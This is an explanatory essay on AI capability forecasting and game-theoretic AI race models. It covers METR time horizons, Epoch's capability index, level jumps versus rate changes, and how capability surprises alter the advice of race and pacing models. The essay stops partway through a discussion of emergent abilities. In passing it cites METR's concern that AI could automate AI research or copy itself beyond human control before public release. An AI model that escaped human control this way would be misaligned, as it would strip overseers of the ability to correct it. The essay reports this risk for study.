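# Whether unexpected AI capabilities invalidate forecasts that hold capability fixed

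## What does it mean to hold AI capability fixed in a forecast?

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting estimates what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what effects on work, security and politics. Most forecasts need a figure for AI capability, and forecasters often choose that figure first and derive the rest from it. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems gained several abilities, notably in cybersecurity and mathematics, sooner than the usual figures implied. How much this undermines a forecast depends on what the forecaster held fixed and how we define "undermines".

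Economists call a number that a model takes as given, and does not explain, an exogenous parameter. ("Model" here means a set of equations or assumptions. Confusingly, people in the field use the same word for an AI system such as GPT-5.) The simplest capability forecast has two of them:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Capability after t months, H(t), starts at H₀ and doubles every d months. H₀ and d are inputs from outside the model, so d would stay at the value the forecaster chose even if companies tripled their spending or used AI for AI research.

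The alternative to holding capability fixed is to make it endogenous, meaning that the model calculates it, for example from investment or from AI doing AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, depicts AI doing AI research as a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, adding to total research effort and making AI more capable again. A modeller who includes this loop must still make many assumptions about it, including how much a gain in researchers' productivity speeds up AI progress. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive makes AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs computing power. One deliberately simple forecast of when AI will automate AI development, in the AI evaluation nonprofit METR's running list of research updates, *Notes*,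 still needs eight parameters.

### Level, growth rate and the list of abilities

The crudest way to hold capability fixed is to assume it stays at today's level. An insurer might price the risk of hacking as if attackers' tools will never improve. Few people would defend this assumption in a field that changes every month, but people make it implicitly whenever they test one system and draw conclusions about "AI".

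A forecast that fixes the growth rate of AI capability still lets the level rise, at a predictable pace. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extrapolated existing trends to judge the risks of the next six months, and it stated that its judgment held "absent a trend break". Many race models, which are formal models of firms or states competing to develop more capable AI, also assume a level or a growth rate rather than deriving it, usually with less warning to the reader.

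A forecast can also fix the list of things AI can do, which is easy to miss because no growth rate appears. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, breaks down a well-known example, the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add 0.7% to economic output over ten years. The estimate starts from a finding that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages. Automation would be profitable for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Labour costs on these tasks fall by about 30%, and since labour is half the cost, total cost falls by 15%. That is a productivity gain of 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives about 0.8%, close to the published figure.

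The 20% figure represents the list of tasks that the forecast assumes AI can do. If AI learned enough new kinds of work to double that share, and every other number stayed the same, the final estimate would double too.

Erdil objects that such lists become outdated. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of AI's abilities did not include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics. Erdil still trusts extrapolation for tasks that AI already does passably, but not for tasks that it cannot do at all. Erdil instead proposes reasoning from the computing power of the human brain, but this method is pretty loose and also relies on exogenous parameters. It spreads its probability evenly over at least fifteen orders of magnitude for the resources needed to find the right algorithm, and arrives at roughly a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

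### How capability gets a number

METR introduced one widely shared measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

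One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. People often misread a two-hour horizon as meaning that the AI can work alone for two hours, but AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. The success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

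By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. That November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One open-ended task asked AI systems to design new evaluations for METR. METR's staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful, even as scores on checkable work such as coding kept rising. A forecaster who extends the coding trend to research judgment is adding an assumption that the time horizon data do not establish.

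The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader. The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each AI system, giving more credit for success on harder tests. The scale has no maximum, and it puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised system may score low despite being very capable in its own field, so a surprising new skill in one area can leave a system's score almost unchanged.

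A third measure, pretraining loss (also called log-perplexity), is how badly a base model predicts unseen text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches systems to write code and solve science problems. Loss could therefore stay on trend while coding ability improved much faster than expected.

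These scales have little in common, so it helps to convert surprises into time. "Months ahead of trend" is how much earlier a capability arrived than the previous trend line implied. For instance, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026 with an ECI of 161.71. The line that Epoch AI fitted to the leading systems since September 2024 reaches that score in early June, so the system was about six weeks ahead. Its score was still well inside Epoch's 90% prediction range for the release date, 157.20 to 164.78. Similarly, CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that several 2025 systems reached METR's predicted task lengths one to three months early.

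How far ahead of the trend GPT-5.5 Pro is depends heavily on which trend line one uses. Epoch also fits a slower trend to the systems that came before "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If that older trend is extended, GPT-5.5 Pro is about three years ahead of it.

All of this concerns systems that outsiders can test. Deployed capability is what released systems can do, and internal capability is what a developer's unreleased systems can do. METR's time horizons cover only public models, and METR tells readers not to treat them as a complete record of the most capable models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots a point for OpenAI's internal model but leaves it out of the fitted line.

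Deployed capability is the right quantity for forecasting what customers will buy, but not for forecasting some dangers. METR noted in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation that the risks from AI automating AI research, or from AI copying itself beyond human control, can arise before any public release. Evidence on internal systems is also scarce. Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's research, including internal data on unreleased models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

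### Four kinds of surprise

A level jump is a one-off gain above trend, after which progress continues at its old rate. A rate change is a lasting change in how fast capability grows. Both seem to have happened in September 2024. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the trend line for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above the older line, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. It then rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the older line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined.

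A new kind of ability differs from faster-than-expected progress because there may be no earlier trend to compare it with, since people don't plot progress on a skill that every system scores zero on. This kind of surprise invalidates Acemoglu's 20% figure, however fast existing skills improve.

People also discover abilities in a system after its release, even though the system itself has not changed, by writing better instructions, connecting it to better tools, or trying something the testers had not. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, mentions agents that wrote a C compiler or moved a large game to a new platform. These jobs would take a person weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured time horizons suggested they could handle. Todd cites an internal Anthropic survey in which four of 18 researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview a 50% chance of being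 able to replace an entry-level colleague after three more months of work on the software around it. When capability is plotted by release date, such discoveries mean that a point already on the chart was too low.

It is hard to tell the kinds apart using a single result. Todd offers four explanations for why Mythos seemed to represent six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index. The result may have been a fluke, or it may have come from an unusually large increase in computing power that Anthropic could not repeat. In either case, the old growth rate would still hold. But the speed-up should last if AI was gaining general skills that speed up further progress, or making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd leans towards the first two explanations but doesn't rule any out.

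### Similar readings, different futures

A hypothetical case shows why the diagnosis matters. Suppose the best AI system has a 50% time horizon of 5 hours, and the horizon has been doubling every 7 months. Then either the doubling time shortens at once to 3.6 months, or a breakthrough in the first year multiplies the horizon by four and progress returns to its old rate.

| | After 13 months | After 25 months | Months ahead of old trend |
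|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend: doubling every 7 months | 18 hours | 59 hours | 0 |
| Rate change: doubling every 3.6 months | 61 hours | 616 hours | 12, then 24 |
| Level jump: fourfold gain, then the old rate | 72 hours | 238 hours | 14, then 14 |

After 13 months both surprises are obvious and look much alike, though if anything the level jump seems bigger. The lines cross just before month 15, and by month 25 the horizon is more than two and a half times as long under the rate change as under the level jump. The last column is the best clue to which surprise has occurred, because the lead over the old trend stays constant after a level jump but keeps growing after a rate change.

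Real measurements are too noisy to distinguish 61 hours from 72. When METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026, the 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. So the forecaster mostly has to wait or look for evidence about causes.

One current dispute is over whether OpenAI's recent pretraining progress is a change in rate or a jump in level. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, which looks like a large rate change. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks most of this is catch-up. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and got the benefit of two years of research at once. That would be closer to a level jump spread over several months. gw offers this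 as the default hypothesis and does not claim to know that it is true.

### What "invalidate" can mean

People who say a surprise has invalidated a forecast may mean any of four things, the mildest being that an input needs revising. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Starting from about 5 hours, the old trend implied somewhat less than 20. Cotra guessed 24, in case progress had already sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The Opus 4.6 result arrived within weeks, and by early March Cotra had raised the guess to over 100 hours.

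A stronger criticism is that the outcome fell outside the stated range. In March that had not happened yet, because the year had ten months left. Even a horizon above 40 hours in December would be only modest evidence against the forecaster, because a well-calibrated range from the 20th to the 80th percentile should miss two times in five. A forecast that gives only a single number cannot fail this test, but that does not make it a better forecast.

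The model's structure may also be wrong, in which case no choice of inputs would make its forecasts accurate. Cotra raises this possibility for the time horizon. Projects that take people months usually break down into smaller pieces, so an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might, with good enough record-keeping, make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work. If it did, the horizon would rise so sharply that no value of d in the doubling formula would be right for long. A level jump, by contrast, leaves the formula intact and requires only a new value of H₀.

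Finally, the recommendation may reverse, and this meaning matters most to anyone acting on a forecast. In the hypothetical case of the 5-hour system, an agency that wants new safety tests ready before the horizon reaches 100 hours would have about 30 months on the old trend, but only about 16 after either the rate change or the level jump. Either change would make a two-year testing programme late, but a one-year programme would still finish in time despite the forecast's error.

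If the threshold is 1,000 hours and the programme takes 36 months, the agency has about 54 months under the old trend and about 40 with the level jump, so it can go ahead in either case. With the faster doubling it has 28 months, so the tests would be ready too late.

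## Would a sudden capability gain change what models of the AI race recommend?

People build models of the AI race partly for advice on whether a government should regulate AI developers, whether two rival states could keep to a moratorium, or whether a company can slow down without losing too much. A simple objection to all of this advice is that the models treat capability or its growth rate as an exogenous parameter, so after the surprises of 2025 and 2026 the advice rests on a wrong input.

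An unexpected capability gain does not by itself invalidate a model's advice, because correcting a wrong input can leave the advice unchanged, strengthen it or reverse it. The way to find out is to add the gain to the model and solve it again. The result also depends on who makes the gain. A breakthrough by the follower can shift the advice in the opposite direction from a breakthrough by the leader, or from one that every developer shares.

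### Lucas's critique of economic models

The objection resembles one that changed economics in the 1970s. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), was writing about large statistical models of national economies. Stripped down, such a model is one equation:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Next year's economy, y(t+1), depends on this year's economy y(t), policy x(t), parameters θ and random shocks ε(t). Economists estimated θ from past data. To test a new policy, they changed x, kept θ fixed and calculated the result.

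Lucas objected that θ would change with policy, because it summarizes how people choose to spend, invest and set wages, and those choices depend on the policy they expect. In the standard example, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, and some economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment permanently low by accepting permanent inflation. But once workers and firms expect the inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the reduction in unemployment fades.

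Lucas accepted that these models forecast the near future well. This was partly because forecasters adjusted their equations after a run of errors, much as AI forecasters refit a trend line after a surprising result. Such adjustments make the next forecast more accurate, but they are not evidence that the model can predict the effect of a new policy.

Part of Lucas's argument applies to AI. How fast capability grows depends on how much money and computing power companies decide to spend on it. A treaty or a tax would change those decisions, and a rival's breakthrough might too. Anyone who treats the past growth rate as fixed when estimating a treaty's effects is making the mistake Lucas described.

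The comparison with Lucas's critique fails for the surprise itself. In a footnote, Lucas separated technological change from the problem he described, treating it as a source of drift unrelated to people revising their decisions. A laboratory's chance discovery of a better training method is a change of this kind. Race models are also closer to what Lucas wanted than the economic models he criticised, because the modeller derives each player's choice from its goals and situation. If the gap between two companies changes, their choices in the model change too. The modeller does usually hold the technology fixed, for example the range of possible capabilities or the top speed of research.

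### A shrinking lead and the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known race model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn once, at random, between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

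A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That would give it a success worth about s − Δ, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can afford this much safety and no more:

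leader's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

The leader's safety therefore depends on its lead, not on the absolute level of capability. A breakthrough that raises both teams' capability equally doesn't change how safe the leader is.

A breakthrough by the follower, however, can increase the risk of disaster. This example uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with invented values. Two teams have enmity 1 and capabilities of 1.6 and 1.0, and the maximum possible capability is 2. The lead is 0.6, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. If the follower suddenly gains 0.5, the lead falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%.

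The risk is highest when the teams are level. If the follower jumped to 2.0, it would lead by 0.4 and the risk would be 60%. If the leader jumped to 2.0 instead, its lead would grow to 1.0 and the risk would fall to zero.

All of this assumes that the teams can see the jump. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know no team's capability, including their own. In the example, teams in the first case choose a safety level equal to half their capability, and teams in the second choose complete safety.

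| What each team knows | Average risk over all possible draws | Risk in the example before the jump | After the follower gains 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 40% | 90% |

In the middle row, the follower becomes safer after its jump because it has less need to cut corners, and it still loses narrowly. The leader never learns how close the race was, so in this model a breakthrough can do less harm than the leader learning about it.

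A third sort of gain would raise μ, the maximum capability. Armstrong and colleagues interpret a high μ as a world in which skill matters far more than skimping on precautions. In the example, raising μ from 2 to 4 cuts the average risk with full information from 42% to 23%. A discovery that lets skilled teams pull much further ahead therefore makes this race safer on average, even if it arrives without warning.

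These comparisons don't cover the case where a rival's capability jumps after the leader has committed to a level of safety, because the model doesn't represent time. Each calculation compares two separate races, one with the old capabilities and one with the new, and assumes that both teams choose their safety levels again from scratch. Armstrong and colleagues mention a dynamic version as a possible refinement, but they chose the simple model.

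*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a policy to the model, in which each firm promises to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. The promise makes losing less bad, so it acts like a cut in enmity. Suppose that both teams in the example pledge half the prize to causes they value halfway between a disaster and keeping the money. Before the jump, the pledge cuts the risk from 40% to 10%. After the jump, it cuts the risk only from 90% to 85%, but both teams are still slightly better off with the pledge, so the advice to sign still holds.

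### When a lead counts for little

A jump also matters less if a lead is a poor guide to who will win. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask whether two rival states could each find it in their own interest to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful thinking. Each state either pauses or races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

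P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is the lead, σ measures uncertainty about the technology, and e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. The leader's chance of winning depends only on Δ/σ. With σ = 1, a lead of 1 gives the leader a 73% chance of winning. If the follower jumps by 2, it is ahead by 1, and the old leader's chance drops to 27%. With σ = 4, the same jump lowers the old leader's chance only from 56% to 44%.

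The jump does not change the advice, whether σ is 1 or 4. A state that races while its rival pauses gains a boost equivalent to only 0.15 of extra lead. When σ is 1 or more, this boost hardly improves the state's chance of winning, and it brings a 15% risk of ruining the victory. Under the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, each state does better to pause, whichever state leads and by however much.

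The figures in the paper use much smaller values of σ, 0.1 and 0.2, where a boost of 0.15 is worth having. At these values, jumps can change the advice in more than one direction. The table below applies the paper's formulas with σ = 0.2 and a winner-takes-all prize worth 1. It compares a race in which the leader is 0.2 ahead with the same race after the follower has caught up.

| Cost of a catastrophe (a safe win is worth 1) | Leader ahead by 0.2 | After the follower catches up |
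|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1 | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause or both race |
| 2 | Both pause | Both pause or both race |
| 4 | Both pause | Both pause |

Where the table gives two outcomes, both are stable, and which one occurs depends on what the states expect each other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust.

When the damage from a catastrophe is set at 1, the follower's breakthrough improves the prospects for a moratorium. While it was behind, the follower had little to lose and raced against a leader that preferred to be careful. Once it catches up, it has enough to lose that a mutual pause becomes possible. When the damage is set at 2, the breakthrough worsens the prospects, because a pause that would have held by itself now needs trust. The breakthrough makes no difference in the top and bottom rows.

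A sudden gain might also change the row, which depends on the cost of a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues list recent developments in AI capabilities among the reasons discussion of the risk is shifting. If a startling result convinced both governments that a catastrophe would cost 2 instead of 1, a follower that remained 0.2 behind would switch from racing to pausing. The model does not predict whether this would happen, because the cost is another exogenous parameter.

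The race is again a single decision, with no later moves. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states know who is ahead. They conjecture that more uncertainty about who is ahead would favour a moratorium. An unexpected breakthrough would probably add to that uncertainty.

### Racing and pacing when capability cannot jump

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) responds to proposals to pace AI development so that safety research can catch up. It models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its starting level plus the sum of its past speeds. Because speed is capped at 1, the model rules out sudden jumps in capability level by assumption and allows rate changes only up to that cap.

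Meanwhile, a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends all profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. Because α is larger than β, profits rise if both firms advance together.

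An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each firm, in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own. In the racing equilibrium, both firms develop at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing equilibrium, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance along it at speed g. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, while the leader chooses whether to wait or press on.

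The pacing equilibrium exists when

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the true hazard, which may change. The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from moving at speed 1 instead of g, so pacing can hold if racing adds at least as much danger as growth. Racing is also an equilibrium if the effective hazard is at most (1 − g)α. Between the two limits, either outcome is possible, and the firms may be stuck in a race both would prefer to leave.

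Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let α be 0.4 and β 0.2, so that α − β is 0.2. Safety advances at g = 0.5, firms discount future profits at a rate r of 0.5, and the hazard anywhere above the threshold is 0.15. The lower limit is 0.10 and the upper limit 0.20, so both equilibria exist. In multiples of a firm's current profit per unit of time, the two paths are worth

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(0.5 − 0.1) = 2.5

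racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + hazard) = 1/(0.5 − 0.2 + 0.15) = 2.22

Now add the level jump that the model forbids. A new training method lifts both firms at once to a distance D above the threshold. Under the definition of the pacing strategy given by Fudenberg and Koh, level firms above the threshold should pause if D is below some cutoff and race if it is above. Pausing means waiting D/g units of time, with flat profits and a continuing risk of disaster, until safety catches up. With these numbers, it is worth

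1.54 + 0.96 × e^(−1.3D)

This equals the 2.22 from racing when D is about 0.26. If a unit of time is a year, such a jump puts the firms about six months ahead of the pacing trend. They should wait for safety to catch up after a smaller jump, but after a larger one, waiting means so much lost growth and continuing danger that racing is worth more to them than restoring safety.

A smaller breakthrough is enough to make a firm prefer racing if only that firm has it, because the firm then has a lead to protect and pausing would let its rival close the gap. With the same numbers, the firm prefers racing once its jump exceeds about 0.18, or a little over four months ahead of trend.

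A rate change works differently because it alters the condition under which pacing is an equilibrium. Suppose that AI tools double the firms' top speed from 1 to 2, while safety still advances at 0.5. The lower limit rises from 0.10 to (2 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.30, twice the actual hazard. Racing is now worth 4.0 against 2.5 for pacing, so pacing is no longer an equilibrium, even for firms exactly at the threshold. Doubling the speed of safety research as well would not restore the equilibrium. Safety would have to advance at 1.25, two and a half times its old rate, for pacing to be worth as much as racing.

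These results depend heavily on the assumption that the hazard is 0.15 whether the firms are slightly or far above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also allow the hazard to rise with distance. If it starts at zero and increases by 0.168 for each unit of distance, the effective hazard is still 0.15, so nothing changes at the threshold, but the response to a surprise does.

| Situation | Constant hazard: pacing or pausing | Constant hazard: racing | Rising hazard: pacing or pausing | Rising hazard: racing |
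|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms at the threshold | 2.50 | 2.22 | 2.50 | 2.22 |
| Both firms jump to 0.5 above it | 2.04 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1.93 |
| Top speed doubles, starting from the threshold | 2.50 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

With the rising hazard, firms should still pause after a jump of 0.5, and the cutoff rises from 0.26 to about 2.9. Doubling the top speed also no longer breaks the pacing equilibrium, because faster firms reach the dangerous region sooner.

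The cutoff remains because Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard rises at a steady or slowing rate, and they prove that racing is then better than pausing at some distance. If the hazard rose at an increasing rate, for instance exponentially, their proof would not apply and pausing could be better at every distance. Nobody has measured how the hazard changes with distance, so the model cannot show whether a given jump should make firms stop or race.

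### Progress that rivals cannot see

A jump in a firm's capability may stay hidden from rivals for months, until the firm deploys the new model. Fudenberg and Koh study this by adding a lag L between developing a model and deploying it. Because a firm sees its rival's progress only on deployment, the rival can race in secret for L units of time and build a lead of L(1 − g) before it is found out.

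When the hazard lies between the two limits, pacing can hold only if the lag is too short to make cheating worthwhile. With the constant hazard of 0.15 and the other numbers as before, the longest such lag is about 1.6 units of time. Pacing can hold with any lag if the hazard is at or above the upper limit, but it cannot hold with even a short lag if the hazard is below the lower limit.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues, who find that teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond to what it sees, and the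 prospect of that response deters its rival from cutting corners.

The hidden-progress result may be too optimistic because it counts risk only from deployed systems, and some dangers arise before release. The strategy that sustains pacing at intermediate hazards also doesn't allow for lucky breakthroughs. A firm keeps pacing as long as everything it observes is consistent with its rival pacing too, and otherwise it races from then on. This is harmless in the model, where only a firm that cheats can get ahead of schedule. If capabilities jump in reality, a firm that made an honest breakthrough would look to its rival like a cheat, and the rival would respond by starting the race that both had avoided.

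Slow news is a problem for stopping as well as for pacing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which a firm's technology is the time it has spent racing, which also rules out jumps, and a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If the delays are long enough, there can be an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. With faster news both stop, though they may go too far by an amount that shrinks as the average delay gets shorter. Faster news does not always help, because it can tempt a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

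### The modellers' reply

A modeller can accept all these calculations and still deny that they count against the theory. Fudenberg and Koh proved that pacing is an equilibrium if the effective hazard is high enough for the given speeds. When the top speed doubles, that condition may no longer hold, but the theorem remains true. The world has moved to another region of the model, and the model already predicts what happens there.

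Some modellers have worked out which recommendations apply under which conditions. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) treat the length of the race as an input and solve the model for short and long races. Developers who ignore safety move s times as fast as careful ones, but risk a setback with probability p. In a short race, developers as a group are better off being careful if p is greater than 1 − 1/s. They will choose to be careful without regulation only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s), so regulation is useful when p is between those two values.

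If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, regulation is useful for risks between 33% and 78%. If a breakthrough makes them 3 times as fast, the range becomes 67% to 89%. At a risk of 80%, regulation was unnecessary before the breakthrough and is needed after it. At a risk of 60%, regulation goes from useful to harmful, at least by the standard of Han and colleagues, who count only the developers' own payoffs. In long races, they would even encourage risk-taking under some conditions, so a sudden gain that brought the finish much closer could reverse that advice. They warn that a regulator needs to know the time-scale of the race before choosing a rule.

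It is hard to see how a sudden capability gain could show some race models to be wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual case for racing towards artificial general intelligence, which it rejects, as a small table of payoffs. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Only the order of these numbers matters, and it makes racing the better choice whatever the other state does. A sudden gain changes the advice only if it changes the order. If racing became so dangerous that racing alone was worth less than mutual restraint, each state would do best to copy the other, and restraint could last.

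But the reply does more to defend the theorem than to help people who use it. A conditional theorem supports a recommendation only once someone supplies the numbers, and a government that assumed the wrong region of the model applied would have acted on bad advice, even if the proof was sound.

Moving to a new region works only for a single jump that nobody expected and nobody expects to see again. If firms know that jumps can happen, they will take them into account, and might stay some distance below the safety threshold or treat a rival's sudden lead as possible bad luck. The value of pacing would then include the chance that a jump will put a firm above the threshold without warning. Changing g or the top speed captures none of this, so the modeller would have to add jumps to the model and solve the game again.

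Some recent models allow for sudden or uneven progress. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game about how developers should release new AI models, takes the capability gain between successive models as an input. In one artificial example, capability rises from 0.64 to 0.74. Protection in this game comes from a temporary gap in capability between the two sides, not from the level they share, much as in Armstrong's model. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a tax-financed fund to calm the race, but warns that the mechanism's main guarantee may fail if capability does not progress steadily.

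Models that let capability change as the race unfolds can also leave out sudden gains. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs whose AI helps with their research, so progress speeds up as capability rises. When the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. But each lab's capability rises smoothly in both cases, because the model leaves out the random timing of breakthroughs.

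Gan tested other speeds for the transition. Gan assumes that the racing labs put half their computing power into research, and looks for a commercial rivalry strong enough to explain this. If the whole transition takes less than about 13 months, no strength of rivalry produces that share. This does not mean that rivalry has stopped mattering. With the strength of rivalry held at its original value, the labs race even faster.

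Gan's model, unlike the others, assigns a hazard to gaining capability as well as to having it. The hazard from gaining capability comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it grows with each gain. Safety research steadily reduces both hazards. A lab that reached a given capability six months early would have six months less safety research to draw on, and with Gan's numbers the total hazard at that point would be about 1.7 times as high.

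## Do AI abilities appear suddenly, or do tests make them look sudden?

Several race models rule out sudden jumps in capability by assumption. Researchers began writing about "emergent abilities" in 2022, and whether AI systems really gain abilities suddenly has been disputed since. The researchers were trying to explain why language models' overall performance improved regularly enough for developers to forecast it, while particular skills seemed to appear suddenly.

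### Smooth loss and abrupt skills

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, described what is predictable about large models and what is not. Pretraining loss follows a scaling law, a simple curve that relates loss to computing power, data and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The curve held over several orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate the loss it would get for a given budget.

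Developers couldn't work out what a system would be able to do before training it. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the full version, with 175 billion, got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

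Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a specific ability, rather than overall loss, to predicting the weather for one day rather than for a season, which is harder. Loss is an average over a huge range of text, and arithmetic makes up so little of that text that a system can learn to add without visibly changing the average.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. The paper lists dozens of examples, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

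One of their cases is a warning to forecasters. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general type, with about eight times as much computing power, and it beat chance without the suggested redesign.

### The scoring argument

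Most of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the tests, according to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. Suppose that an answer has L parts, that a system gets each part right with probability p, and that only a completely correct answer earns a mark. If mistakes are independent of each other,

chance of a mark = p^L

The table applies this formula to tasks of ten and thirty steps. The last column is for someone who can try the ten-step task ten times and needs to succeed only once.

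| Accuracy per step | Ten steps | Thirty steps | Ten steps, at least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 0.002% | 25% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% | 68% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% | 99% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | over 99% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 70% to 80% adds only 8 percentage points to the chance of getting all ten steps right, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 25.

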